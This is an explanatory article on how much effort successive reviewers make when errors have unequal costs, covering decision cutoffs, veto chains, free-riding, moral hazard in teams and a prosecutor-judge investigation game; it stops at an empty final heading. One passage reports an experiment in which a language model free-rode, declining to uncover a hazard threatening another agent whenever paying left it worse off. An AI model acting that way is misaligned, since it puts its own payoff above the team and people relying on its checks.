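# How Much Effort Successive Reviewers Make When Their Errors Have Unequal Costs

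## Reviewers, two kinds of error, and the cost of effort

In sequential review, several people check a decision in turn before it takes effect. Banks approve large loans this way, appeal courts review trial courts' decisions, and software companies have one engineer read another's code before release. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first one missed. But each reviewer also chooses how hard to check, knows that others are checking too, and may lose far more from one kind of mistake than from the other. Economists therefore study sequential review as a game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

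Suppose an insurer uses software to read a claim and draft a decision to pay it. A clerk compares the draft with the file, a supervisor signs, and the money goes out. The clerk and the supervisor are reviewers, which means that each receives an item, here the draft, and can approve or reject it. Some drafts are bad because the policy does not cover the loss or the claimant invented it. The rest are good. Telling them apart takes effort, which in this field means costly checking that lowers the chance of a mistake.

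A reviewer commits a wrongful approval by letting a bad item through and a wrongful rejection by blocking a good one. A reviewer's error cost is the loss that reviewer suffers from one such error, and it may be very different from the loss to everyone else. For example, a clerk who pays a fraudulent claim may have to explain it to an auditor. Refusing a valid claim hurts the claimant, but the claimant may never complain, in which case the clerk loses nothing.

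Statisticians call the two errors type I and type II, but which error is which varies between sources. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, the assumption from which a test starts, so the label depends on the assumption an author chooses. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) uses type I for the rejection of a good project. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) addresses the same screening problem but uses type I for the acceptance of a bad project. In signal detection, a type I error is a false alarm, which is a wrongful rejection if the alarm means that an item is bad.

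### When one reviewer should reject

Suppose a reviewer has finished checking and thinks the item is bad with probability q. Write C_A for the cost of a wrongful approval and C_R for the cost of a wrongful rejection. Approving loses C_A if the item turns out bad, so the expected loss from approving is q × C_A. Rejecting loses C_R if the item was good, an expected loss of (1 − q) × C_R. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

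q × C_A > (1 − q) × C_R, which rearranges to q > C_R / (C_A + C_R).

The fraction on the right is the decision cutoff. If approving a bad item costs 9 and rejecting a good one costs 1, the cutoff is 1/10, so the reviewer should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being bad. At exactly 10%, either choice loses 0.9 on average. At 20%, approving loses 1.8 and rejecting loses 0.8, so the reviewer should reject, even though four out of five items rejected at that probability will be good. Swapping the two costs raises the cutoff to 90%. A high rate of wrongful rejection therefore doesn't prove that the reviewing is bad, since it may be the best response to unequal costs.

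The same rule can be stated as a threshold on the strength of the evidence. Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, model a line of people who each receive a private signal and then decide in turn. The first person compares a likelihood ratio (how many times likelier the signal is if the item is bad than if it is good) with a threshold that depends on the costs of the two errors and the share of bad items. If 1% of items are bad, passing a bad item costs 9, and rejecting a good one costs 1, the threshold is 11. A weaker signal leaves the probability that the item is bad under 10%, so the item should pass.

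All this concerns what a reviewer does with a belief. The reviewer also chooses how much work to put into forming it. This separate choice has its own threshold, the effort cutoff, which is the risk of error below which the reviewer finds checking not worth the effort.

### Two reviewers whose reliability stays fixed

Sah and Stiglitz (*American Economic Review*, 1986) compared centralised and market economies by modelling two arrangements of fallible reviewers. In their "hierarchy", a lower bureau screens every project and forwards those it approves to a higher bureau, which screens them again. A project goes ahead only if both approve. In their "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects can go to another firm, and one approval is enough.

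The first arrangement is a veto chain, since any reviewer can stop an item. The second gives every item a second chance. (There is another trap in the vocabulary here. Sah and Stiglitz reserve the phrase "veto hierarchy" for an organisation that accepts a project unless both levels veto it, which amounts to the second-chance arrangement.)

Suppose two reviewers each independently approve a given item with probability p. A veto chain then approves it with probability p², and the second-chance arrangement with probability p(2 − p). The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive for good and bad items alike. So the veto chain always has fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful rejections, and which arrangement is better depends on the costs of the two errors.

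Suppose each of the insurer's reviewers misses 10% of bad drafts and blocks 5% of good ones. Two reviewers in a veto chain miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of bad drafts. A good draft passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so the chain blocks 9.75% of good drafts. Suppose also that 10 out of 1,000 drafts are bad. The losses below count only errors, not the reviewers' time.

| Arrangement | Bad drafts approved | Good drafts blocked | Loss at costs of 100 and 1 | Loss at costs of 10 and 1 |
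|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 49.5 | 149.5 | 59.5 |
| Veto chain of two | 0.1 | 96.5 | 106.5 | 97.5 |
| Two reviewers, one approval suffices | 1.9 | 2.5 | 192.5 | 21.5 |

When a wrongful approval costs 100 times as much as a wrongful rejection, adding the supervisor cuts the total loss from 149.5 to 106.5. When it costs 10 times as much, adding the same supervisor, who is no less competent, raises the loss from 59.5 to 97.5, which is barely better than having no reviewers at all. The insurer would do far better to have the supervisor reconsider drafts that the clerk has rejected.

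The decision cutoff explains the reversal. In a veto chain, the supervisor changes the outcome only by objecting to a draft that the clerk approved. That happens to about 48 of the 1,000 drafts, and an average of 0.9 of those 48 are bad, so each has about a 1.9% chance of being bad. With costs of 100 and 1, the cutoff is just under 1%, and the insurer should reject these drafts. With costs of 10 and 1, the cutoff is about 9%, and it should pay them. Sah and Stiglitz make the same argument in general terms. Nobody disputes what to do with a project that both reviewers like or both dislike, so the answer depends only on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth having.

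Unequal costs alone therefore don't justify adding a veto. The supervisor prevents 0.9 wrongful approvals but causes 47 more wrongful rejections, so the extra veto is worthwhile only if one wrongful approval costs more than about 52 wrongful rejections. The share of bad items matters as much as the costs do. If a wrongful approval costs 10 and a wrongful rejection costs 1, the extra veto becomes worthwhile when a little over 5% of the drafts are bad, compared with 1% in the example. Li and Hai prove a version of this for panels of any size, showing that the number of approvals the best rule requires never falls as bad items become more common or more costly to approve.

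The 1% in the example also assumes that the clerk and the supervisor err independently. If both trust the same misleading document, the supervisor misses the same drafts as the clerk, and together they let through 10% of bad drafts, the same as one reviewer would. Li and Hai show that any positive correlation between errors on bad items makes a veto chain wrongly approve more of them than it would if the errors were independent. With near-perfect correlation, a panel of any fixed size behaves like a single member. This is a practical concern for automated review, because when Li and Hai asked the same language model the same question several times, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority vote of three such answers reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average.

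### Reviewers who respond to one another

The table assumes that the clerk works the same way whether or not a supervisor follows, and that the supervisor ignores the clerk. Real reviewers adjust to each other, first of all in how strict they are. The clerk removes most of the bad drafts, so only one of the roughly 941 that reach the supervisor is bad, and the share of bad drafts has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%. In the model Seo and colleagues use, the second person treats the first decision as one more piece of evidence. With costs of 9 and 1, a supervisor who reasons this way should object only if the evidence is more than 100 times as likely with a bad draft as with a good one, compared with 11 times for the clerk.

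Sah and Stiglitz let their reviewers choose how strict to be and find the same tendency. Reviewers in a veto chain set a lower bar than reviewers in the second-chance arrangement, because a colleague has already checked the project or will check it next. Both reviewers choose their standards to maximise the whole organisation's profit, and a lower bar for each achieves this when a project has to clear two. Once reviewers adjust in this way, the veto chain need not reject more bad projects than the second-chance arrangement. With fixed reviewers, a poorer mix of projects favours the veto chain, but Sah and Stiglitz give an example where reviewers set their own standards, good and bad projects have equal stakes, and the second-chance arrangement earns more whenever fewer than half of the projects are good.

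Reviewers also adjust their effort, which causes a bigger problem. In the earlier example, with 1,000 drafts and a cost of 100 per wrongful approval, the insurer loses 1,000 if nobody checks (ignoring wrongful rejections). One careful check reduces the loss to 100, saving 900. A second reduces it to 10, saving 90. The second check takes the same work but saves a tenth as much, because the first has already prevented most of the loss.

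Suppose that checking the whole batch costs a reviewer 300 in time and trouble, and that both reviewers care about the insurer's losses as if they were their own. If the clerk checks, the supervisor would spend 300 to save only 90, and so signs without checking. If the supervisor signs without checking, the clerk would save 300 by stopping but lose 900, and so keeps checking. These choices are an equilibrium because neither reviewer gains by changing only their own choice. It is also an equilibrium for the supervisor to check and the clerk to approve everything without checking. Two careful checks are not an equilibrium, since either reviewer would gain by stopping.

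Free-riding is making less effort because another reviewer is expected to catch the error. In this example it does the insurer no harm, because a second check would cost 300 and save only 90. The insurer is harmed when the reviewers bear too little of the loss. If each bears a quarter, the first check is worth 225 to whoever does it but still costs 300, so neither checks. The insurer then loses 1,000, when a check costing 300 would have saved it 900. A lone reviewer bearing a quarter of the loss wouldn't check either, so free-riding is a separate problem, and it can appear even where reviewers bear every loss in full.

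The insurer would pay for careful checking if it could observe it, but it usually cannot, because a signature looks the same whether or not anyone read the file. Economists call this hidden effort or hidden action, and they call the resulting problem moral hazard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), a background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the standard case, in which one party hires another, cannot observe what the other does, and so risks actions that benefit the person hired but leave the two worse off in total. Results are often a poor substitute for observation, since a supervisor who signs all 1,000 drafts unread is still right 990 times.

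Paying reviewers out of their joint result has a limit as a remedy, which Holmstrom (1982) found for teams in general in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. In the model, each member chooses an effort that the others cannot observe, the team's output depends on everyone's effort, and a rule divides the output among the members according to its size. The team does best if each member keeps working until a little more effort adds no more to output than it costs, but each member receives only a share of what the effort adds. With two equal partners, work that adds 10 to the output and costs 6 brings the person who does it only 5, so it isn't done. To fix this, the rule would have to give every member the whole of any addition to output, which is impossible because they are dividing the same sum. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof.

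That argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Border's full proof covers the other rules too. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so each member's pay has to drop by enough to deter that member from slacking. The combined drop would have to exceed the fall in output, which is impossible when the team is paid exactly what it produces.

A team can prevent slacking if it doesn't always share out its whole output. Border gives an example in which each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus exceeds the member's cost of effort, and the bonuses add up to less than the output. A member who slacks at all loses the entire bonus, so full effort is an equilibrium. Someone outside the team has to run such a scheme, which Holmstrom sees as a reason for firms to separate ownership from labour.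 The scheme is hard to apply to reviewers because it needs a joint result that reveals any shortfall, and a fraudulent claim that two people approved may come to light years later or never.

These predictions assume that people weigh only their own costs and losses. Malenfant (2026) tested that assumption on AI systems in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In the game, an agent could keep a reward for its own task or give it up and pay to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent's decision. Malenfant varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent who paid. Uncovering the hazard always made the team better off, but below a certain share it left the agent who paid worse off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the theory almost exactly, never paying just below that share and always paying just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so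 left it worse off, although it ranked the payoffs correctly every time.

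## Two checkers in a row: who works, and on which error

The clerk and the supervisor in the last example could only check the whole batch or sign it unread. Most checking comes in degrees. A reviewer can skim a file, read it through or compare every figure with its source, and tends to find fewer errors with each further hour. A small model of this kind of checking can be solved exactly for one checker and for two. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and do not come from a real insurer.

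### How much one checker checks

Suppose a draft reaches the clerk with probability p of containing an error. The clerk makes an effort r, corrects any error that turns up, and sends the draft on. The chance that an error remains falls from p to p × e^(−kr), where k measures how productive the checking is. With k = 1, every 0.7 units of effort halve the remaining risk. Each unit costs the clerk w, and an error that escapes costs C, so the clerk's expected loss is

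C × p × e^(−kr) + w × r.

A little more effort reduces the first term at a rate of k × C × (the risk that remains) and raises the second at a rate of w. The clerk therefore keeps going as long as the remaining risk is above

w / (kC)

and stops on reaching it. This is the effort cutoff. If p is below the cutoff to begin with, the clerk doesn't check at all. If p is above it, the clerk makes an effort of (1/k) × ln(pkC/w).

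Whenever the clerk checks, the escape rate equals the cutoff, whatever the starting risk p. With k = w = 1 and C = 100, the cutoff is 1%. The clerk spends 3.7 units of effort on each draft if 40% of drafts contain an error, 3.0 units if 20% do, and 0.7 units if 2% do. In all three cases, 1% of drafts go out with an error. Better drafts save the clerk effort, but they lower the escape rate only when the starting risk is below the cutoff and the clerk stops checking.

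*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives this result for people who check AI drafts and traces the mathematics to Bernard Koopman's work on search theory in the 1940s and 1950s. Koopman found that a searcher should look only where the target is likely enough to be, and should leave every place searched with the same chance of a miss. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and undoing one that has escaped takes ten hours. The cutoff is then about 0.85%. It falls if checking becomes easier or if escaped errors have worse consequences for the person who checks. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) reaches the same cutoff in a model where the burden of effort depends on a queue of waiting work.

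The escape rate stays constant only if the checker knows the risk. A clerk who thinks a 20% risk is 2% stops after 0.7 units of effort, believing that 1% of drafts still contain an error when 10% do. This mistake raises the clerk's loss, including effort, from 4.0 to 10.7. Overestimating the risk does less harm. A clerk who thinks a 5% risk is 50% checks far too much, but loses only 1.4 more than with the correct estimate. Effort may also rise less smoothly than the formula implies, since an AI reviewer that Lijo tested nearly always checked either every figure or none.

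### An error too cheap to look for

Now suppose the software drafts refusals as well as payments. The clerk checks payments to prevent wrongful approvals and checks refusals to prevent wrongful rejections, choosing a separate effort for each. The cutoff is w/(kC_A) for payments and w/(kC_R) for refusals.

Suppose 20% of draft payments and 20% of draft refusals are wrong. Paying a fraudulent claim costs the clerk 100, as before, and refusing a valid one costs the clerk 4, because few claimants complain. The cutoff for payments is 1%, so the clerk spends 3.0 units of effort on each. The cutoff for refusals is 25%, which is higher than the 20% risk of error, so the clerk doesn't read them and 20% stay wrong.

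The claimant's own loss doesn't affect this choice, and neither does a small penalty for the clerk. Raising the clerk's cost from 4 to 5 only lowers the cutoff to 20%, which isn't enough to change what the clerk does. At a cost of 10, the clerk starts to read refusals and halves the share that are wrong.

### Adding a supervisor

In the payments example, each draft now goes from the clerk to a supervisor, who would lose 50 from an escaped error. The starting risk is again 20%, and k and w are 1 for both. If the clerk makes an effort of r₁ and the supervisor r₂, the remaining risk is 20% × e^−(r₁ + r₂), which depends only on their total effort. Working alone, the clerk would stop at a risk of 1%, after 3.0 units of effort. The supervisor, also working alone but with half as much to lose, would stop at 2%, after 2.3 units.

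Suppose first that the supervisor cannot see how much the clerk has done. In equilibrium the clerk does all the work. The supervisor expects a risk of 1%, below the supervisor's cutoff, and so signs without checking. The clerk expects no help and so makes the full effort. This is the only equilibrium. If the supervisor were working, total effort would stop at 2.3 units, the clerk would want to add more, and the supervisor would then gain by doing less. The escape rate is 1%, the same as it would be without a supervisor.

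Suppose the clerk leaves a log of the work, and the supervisor reads it before deciding what to do. The clerk knows that the supervisor will reduce any risk above 2% to 2%. Doing nothing therefore costs the clerk 2% of 100, or 2. Doing the full work costs 3.0 in effort and 1 in remaining errors, or 4.0 in total. A modest effort doesn't help the clerk, because each unit only saves the supervisor a unit and the escape rate stays at 2%. So the clerk does nothing, and twice as many errors escape as when the clerk worked alone.

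| Arrangement | Clerk's effort | Supervisor's effort | Escape rate | Clerk's loss | Supervisor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk first, effort hidden | 3.0 | 0 | 1% | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Clerk first, effort visible | 0 | 2.3 | 2% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Supervisor first, effort visible | 3.0 | 0 | 1% | 4.0 | 0.5 |

A clerk with enough at stake works even when observed. Doing nothing costs the clerk 2% of the stake, which is the cost to the clerk of an escaped error. That loss grows in proportion to the stake, while the cost of doing the work grows only with the stake's logarithm. With the supervisor's stake at 50, the clerk starts to work when the clerk's own stake exceeds about 245.

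That threshold rises with the risk, so a clerk may check drafts when errors are rare but not when they are common. For example, a clerk with a stake of 200 checks the drafts if 4% contain errors, and 0.5% escape. If 20% contain errors, the clerk leaves all the drafts to the supervisor, and 2% escape. Worse drafts take more work to check, so the clerk gains more by avoiding that work.

The example is a special case of a result about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats the reliability of a computer system as such a good. When reliability depends on the sum of people's efforts and nobody sees what the others do, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if someone else could do it at lower cost. Adding more people with the same stake leaves the total effort unchanged. When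 one person moves first and the other watches, reliability is the same or lower. Varian showed the same in 1994 for contributions to public goods in general. The first mover benefits from being able to commit to doing nothing, a threat that a clerk with more to lose cannot make believable when effort is hidden.

Varian concludes that the person with the lower ratio should go first. If the supervisor goes first and does nothing, the clerk brings the risk down to 1% (last row of the table). Going first rather than second also saves the supervisor more than it saves the clerk, 2.8 against 2.0, so the two might reach the better order by bargaining.

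Neither order gives the best joint outcome. An escaped error costs the pair 150 in total, which would justify checking until the risk is 0.67%. Varian shows that when efforts are simultaneous, a fine equal to the other person's loss corrects this if it falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. When effort is visible, it matters who checks last. Fining the clerk 50 for each escaped error raises the clerk's stake to 150, but the clerk still does nothing, because that costs 3 and working costs 4.4. Fining the supervisor 100 solves the problem, because the supervisor has nobody to rely on and keeps checking until the risk is 0.67%.

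### When both of them check

One person does all the work in this model because the clerk and the supervisor can find the same errors, and neither's chance of finding one depends on what the other has missed. Suppose instead that only the supervisor can recognise a quarter of the errors, and that these occur in 5% of drafts. With effort hidden, the clerk now makes 1.1 units of effort and the supervisor 1.6, and 2% of drafts leave with an error, compared with 6% if the clerk worked alone. A second reviewer with different knowledge therefore has a reason to work and can catch errors that the first cannot. If the reviewers share blind spots, like the correlated errors that Li and Hai measured in language models, some errors will remain however much effort both make.

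The clerk also has to know the supervisor's stake. If the clerk thinks there is a 50% chance that the supervisor has nothing to lose, perhaps because the supervisor is about to retire, the clerk can no longer count on an escape rate of 2%. The clerk would then lose 11 on average by doing nothing, because half the time all the errors would go through. So the clerk returns to the full 3.0 units of effort, and the escape rate returns to 1%.

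Effort in the model is also unlimited, in that another hour always removes the same share of the remaining errors. Bartolucci and Vivo add errors that no amount of review can find. If a tenth of all errors are of this kind, the escape rate for a lone clerk is no longer constant but rises from 3% when 20% of drafts contain errors to 5% when 40% do. In a short document, though, a reviewer can check everything, and the cutoff then determines only whether to start. Lijo's test used briefs with nine figures, and a reviewer who looked up all nine let no errors through.

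### What people do in experiments

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested Varian's model with students who played for money. Two players each had 17 tokens to keep or put into a shared account that paid them both, and one player earned more from the account than the other. The model predicted a total contribution of 15 tokens if they chose at the same time, and only 6 if the player with more to gain went first and the other saw that player's contribution. The actual averages were 14.3 and 10.2. Having the player with more to gain go first reduced the total by about half as much as the model predicted.

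The split between the players was also less lopsided, because second movers retaliated. When the player with less to gain went first, the second mover gave less than self-interest required in 49% of games. Most of this retaliation followed a first contribution of two tokens or fewer. Similarly, a clerk who leaves everything to the supervisor risks annoying the supervisor, who may then let errors through. In another version, the stakes were so unequal that the first mover should have paid for everything, and behaviour came very close to the theory. That version corresponds to a clerk with a stake above 245.

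Experiments on inspection give the model less support. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated X-ray images for a rare letter, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's results, neither spent less time than people working alone. In another experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first and were accurate for most of the session. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant.

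The model predicts that a first checker whose effort is visible will make less of it, but these first inspectors, if anything, worked harder. Cymek suggests that knowing a colleague would see their results may have motivated them. Each participant received a flat 20 euros, so an error cost nobody money and the experiment doesn't test how people respond to unequal stakes. The marks also showed only what the first inspector had found, not how long the search had taken. Still, the result suggests that concern for a colleague's opinion can outweigh the temptation to leave the work to that colleague.

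### The two errors pull in different directions

In the cases so far, either reviewer could prevent the error alone. The same is true of wrongful approval in a veto chain. A bad draft gets through only if both reviewers miss it, so the more one reviewer does, the less the other's effort adds. Economists call such efforts substitutes, and they give each reviewer a reason to free-ride. The comparison of hidden and visible effort gives the same result whether the reviewers correct bad drafts or block them.

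Efforts against wrongful rejection, by contrast, are complements, because the more careful one reviewer is, the more the other's care helps. A good draft gets through a veto chain only if both reviewers judge it correctly. If the supervisor blocks half of all good drafts, half of the clerk's care over good drafts is wasted.

Suppose a careless reviewer blocks half of good drafts and a careful one blocks none. Every good draft that gets through is worth 10 each to the clerk and the supervisor. Being careful reduces a reviewer's gain by 4 per good draft, and each reviewer must commit to it in advance, for example by learning all the exceptions in the policy. The table gives the clerk's average gain per good draft, followed by the supervisor's.

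| | Supervisor careful | Supervisor careless |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk careful | 6 and 6 | 1 and 5 |
| Clerk careless | 5 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

If the supervisor is careful, the clerk does better by being careful too (6 against 5). If the supervisor is careless, the clerk does better by being careless (2.5 against 1). The same holds for the supervisor, so there is one equilibrium in which both are careful and another in which both are careless and together block three quarters of the good drafts. Both prefer the careful equilibrium, but each does better by being careful only if they think the other is at least 60% likely to be careful. They can therefore end up in the worse equilibrium even though they agree about who should do the work, unlike reviewers whose efforts are substitutes.

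Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described an extreme case, the "weakest-link" rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the total, and noted that it tends to arise where each person has a veto. Varian finds a range of equilibria under this rule, from no effort to the most that the least motivated person would choose. Charging people for failures is not enough in general to produce the right effort in this case. A penalty for anyone whose care falls below a set standard can produce it, partly because each person then knows what to expect of the others.

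Visible effort doubled the rate at which wrongful approvals escaped, but it helps with wrongful rejections. If the supervisor can see whether the clerk is careful, the supervisor will match the clerk's effort. The clerk then has a choice between 6 and 2.5, and takes care. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule also, only the best equilibrium survives when people move in turn. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed the theory when players moved in turn, but found only partial progress towards the ideal outcome when they chose simultaneously.

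A chain can also escape the careless equilibrium when neither reviewer sees how careful the other is, provided they decide whether to take care separately for each draft. A good draft that reaches the supervisor has already got past the clerk, so care over it is worth 5 to the supervisor and costs 4, however careless the clerk was with other drafts. The clerk can work this out, and so takes care too. The careless equilibrium is a danger mainly where care depends on training, staffing or habits that the reviewers settle beforehand.

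The pattern reverses when one approval is enough. A good draft is lost only if both reviewers reject it, so their efforts against wrongful rejection become substitutes. A bad draft is also stopped only if both reject it, which makes their efforts against wrongful approval complements. The table still applies if a careless reviewer approves half of bad drafts and each reviewer gains 10 for every bad draft stopped. In either arrangement, reviewers are tempted to free-ride on preventing the error that the second reviewer was added to prevent. For example, if an insurer adds a second reviewer with a veto because fraud is expensive, each reviewer has a reason to put less effort into catching it.

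Machines can have the same two structures. A series system works only if every component works, just as a good draft passes a veto chain only if both reviewers work. A parallel system needs only one working component, just as one alert reviewer is enough to stop a bad draft. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, analysed the conflicts over who provides reliability in each system. *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* reports a laboratory experiment on both systems, in which 72 people were paired with a new partner every round and decided how many tokens to spend on maintaining their own part of a shared machine. In the series system, theory predicted that either both partners would spend 6 tokens or both would spend nothing. In the parallel system, the predicted average was 3 tokens.

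Once the players knew how spending affected reliability, they spent an average of 4.8 tokens in the series system and 2.5 in the parallel one. The parallel result is close to the prediction. In the last round of the series game, the average was 4.6, significantly different from both 0 and 6, and individual spending varied widely. Players had a different partner each round, so they had to guess how careful a stranger would be. After 30 rounds with full information, they had still not all settled on the same level of spending.

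## A prosecutor and a judge who each hope the other will investigate

In an inquisitorial legal system such as Germany's, prosecutors are supposed to be impartial, rather than argue one side against the defence as they do in an adversarial system. They investigate to help the court find the truth, and the judge can investigate too. Both want the same verdict, but investigating takes effort, so each would rather the other did it. *You go First!* (Christmann and Kirstein, 2020) models this situation as a game. The title comes from a German saying about people who share a goal but want someone else to take the unpleasant first step.

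The prosecutor can drop a case and the judge can acquit, so a conviction needs both officials. They form a veto chain that reviews accusations. Convicting an innocent person is a wrongful approval, and letting a guilty person go is a wrongful rejection. Christmann and Kirstein call the second error a wrongful acquittal, even if the case never reaches court.

The game has three stages. The prosecutor decides whether to investigate, and then whether to drop the case or bring a charge. If the prosecutor brings a charge, the judge can investigate, or can convict or acquit without investigating. An investigation by either official always reveals the truth. The judge doesn't know whether the prosecutor investigated. Christmann and Kirstein defend this assumption in the published version of *You go first!* (2023), arguing that a judge can never fully work out a prosecutor's effort from the case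 records.

Both officials know γ, the initial probability of guilt. Each loses H if a guilty person goes free and αH if an innocent person goes to prison, where α is greater than 1. An investigation costs the prosecutor c_P and the judge c_J. The prosecutor's cost is lower because the prosecutor's office has more resources and works closely with the police. A trial costs each of them T, and losing in court costs the prosecutor a further L, mainly in reputation.

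### How sure the judge must be

For a judge who has not investigated, the decision cutoff from the insurance example applies. A wrongful approval costs αH and a wrongful rejection costs H, so the judge should reject the accusation if the chance of innocence is above H / (αH + H), or 1 / (1 + α). The judge should therefore convict if the probability of guilt, μ, is high enough that

μ > α / (1 + α).

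This is the model's version of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The number α is how many guilty people society would let go to avoid convicting one innocent person. If α is 10, the judge must be at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt to convict.

The threshold applies only to a judge who has decided not to investigate. A judge who can find out the truth for 20 may prefer to do so even when the evidence is strong enough to convict.

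### Two outcomes with the same verdicts

Suppose 80% of defendants in a certain kind of case are guilty. Let H be 100 and α be 10, so that a wrongful conviction is a loss of 1,000 to each official. Investigating adds 4 to the prosecutor's loss or 20 to the judge's, and T and L are both 5. The table gives the prosecutor's average loss per case, followed by the judge's. It omits acquittal without investigation, which is never the judge's best choice here.

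| | Judge investigates | Judge convicts without investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor investigates, charges only the guilty | 8 and 20 | 8 and 4 |
| Prosecutor charges everyone without investigating | 6 and 25 | 205 and 205 |
| Prosecutor drops every case | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 |

In one equilibrium, the judge convicts without investigating, so the prosecutor's best choice is to investigate, for a loss of 8. Every defendant in court is then guilty, so the judge has no reason to investigate. In another, the judge always investigates, so charging everyone lowers the prosecutor's loss by 2. One defendant in five is then innocent, and the judge would lose 205 by convicting them all but only 25 by investigating.

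In both equilibria the court convicts every guilty defendant and no innocent one, but the total cost is lower when the prosecutor investigates. In Christmann and Kirstein's payoff table, the prosecutor then loses c_P + γT, which is 4 + 4, and the judge loses γT, which is 4, for a total of 12. When the judge investigates instead, the prosecutor loses T + (1 − γ)L, which is 5 + 1, and the judge loses T + c_J, which is 5 + 20, for a total of 31. The difference of 19 consists of 16 for the higher cost of the judge's investigation, 2 for trying innocent people, and 1 for the damage to the prosecutor's reputation. The model leaves out what a trial costs innocent defendants, so it understates the difference.

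Free-riding makes the prosecutor better off by only 2 and the judge worse off by 21. Even so, neither official can move to the better equilibrium alone. In the previous section's model, effort came in degrees, and when it was hidden, the same person always did all the work. Here an investigation is all or nothing, so an official who expects the other to investigate has nothing to add, and either can end up doing the work. Letting the judge see the prosecutor's effort would not help in this example, because a prosecutor who did nothing could still count on the judge to investigate.

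### When guilt is less likely or more likely

For the prosecutor to investigate while the judge free-rides, investigating must be cheaper for the prosecutor than dropping the case, and also cheaper than charging without investigating and risking a wrongful conviction. These conditions give a lower and an upper limit:

c_P / (H − T) < γ < 1 − c_P / (αH + T).

In the example, the limits are 4.2% and 99.6%.

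For the judge to investigate while the prosecutor free-rides, both officials must prefer this to their alternatives. The judge must prefer investigating to acquitting without investigating, which requires γ > c_J/H, and to convicting without investigating, which requires γ < 1 − c_J/(αH). The prosecutor must prefer charging everyone to dropping the case, which requires γ > (T + L)/(H + L), and to investigating, which requires

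(1 − γ) × (T + L) < c_P.

The left side of this last condition is what a prosecutor who doesn't investigate expects to lose by taking innocent people to court. The prosecutor can free-ride only if this expected loss is less than the cost of an investigation. In the example, guilt must therefore be at least 60% likely, the strictest of the three lower limits. The upper limit is 98%.

| Probability of guilt | What happens in the example |
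|---|---|
| Below 4% | The prosecutor drops the case |
| 4% to 60% | The prosecutor investigates |
| 60% to 98% | Either the prosecutor or the judge investigates |
| 98% to 99.6% | The prosecutor investigates |
| Above 99.6% | The prosecutor charges and the judge convicts, and neither investigates |

Between 4% and 20%, the prosecutor may also drop every case, because the judge would acquit anyone who came to court.

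The 91% threshold for conviction doesn't appear in the table because the judge still investigates just above it. At 95%, guilt is already beyond reasonable doubt, but convicting without investigating would give the judge an expected loss of 50, compared with a loss of only 20 from investigating. The limits that matter at the top of the table are the points where the judge and prosecutor stop investigating. The judge stops when the chance of innocence falls below 2%, and the prosecutor when it falls below 0.4%.

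### When neither can be sure of the other

Wherever both of these equilibria exist, there is also a third, in which each official investigates some of the time. The prosecutor investigates with probability

[(1 − γ)αH − c_J] / [(1 − γ)(αH − c_J)],

and the judge investigates a charge with probability

[(1 − γ)(αH + T) − c_P] / [(1 − γ)(αH − L)].

In the example, these probabilities are 92% and 99%. At these rates, each official is indifferent between investigating and not. If the prosecutor investigates 92% of cases, 2% of the defendants in court are innocent. Convicting every defendant would then cost the judge 20 on average, the same as investigating. The judge investigates just often enough that the prosecutor loses 8 whether investigating or not.

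The combined loss is 28.4, nearly as high as when the judge does all the investigating. Most of the waste is duplication, since both officials investigate in 73% of cases. Occasionally neither does, and the court convicts an innocent person in about one case in 6,100, but no guilty person goes free.

### A higher standard of proof

A natural response to wrongful convictions is to demand stronger proof, which in the model means a higher α. Raising α from 10 to 20 lifts the threshold for conviction from 91% to 95%. It also widens the range in which the judge might investigate, because the upper limit, 1 − c_J/(αH), rises from 98% to 99%. A judge with more to lose from a wrongful conviction is willing to investigate even when guilt is very likely, so the prosecutor can leave more cases to the judge. The lower limit stays at 60%, because a prosecutor who relies on the judge to investigate expects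 no wrongful convictions.

In the 2020 paper, Christmann and Kirstein state that in the third equilibrium a higher α makes the judge investigate less, leaves the prosecutor's effort unchanged and so causes more wrongful convictions. Their formulas imply the opposite. When α rises from 10 to 20, the prosecutor's probability of investigating rises from 92% to 96% and the judge's from 99.0% to 99.5%. Wrongful convictions fall from one case in 6,100 to one in about 24,700. The published version corrects the claim. A higher standard of proof reduces wrongful convictions, but partly by making the officials duplicate more work, and it does not lead the cheaper investigator to take the job.

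### Making the prosecutor go first

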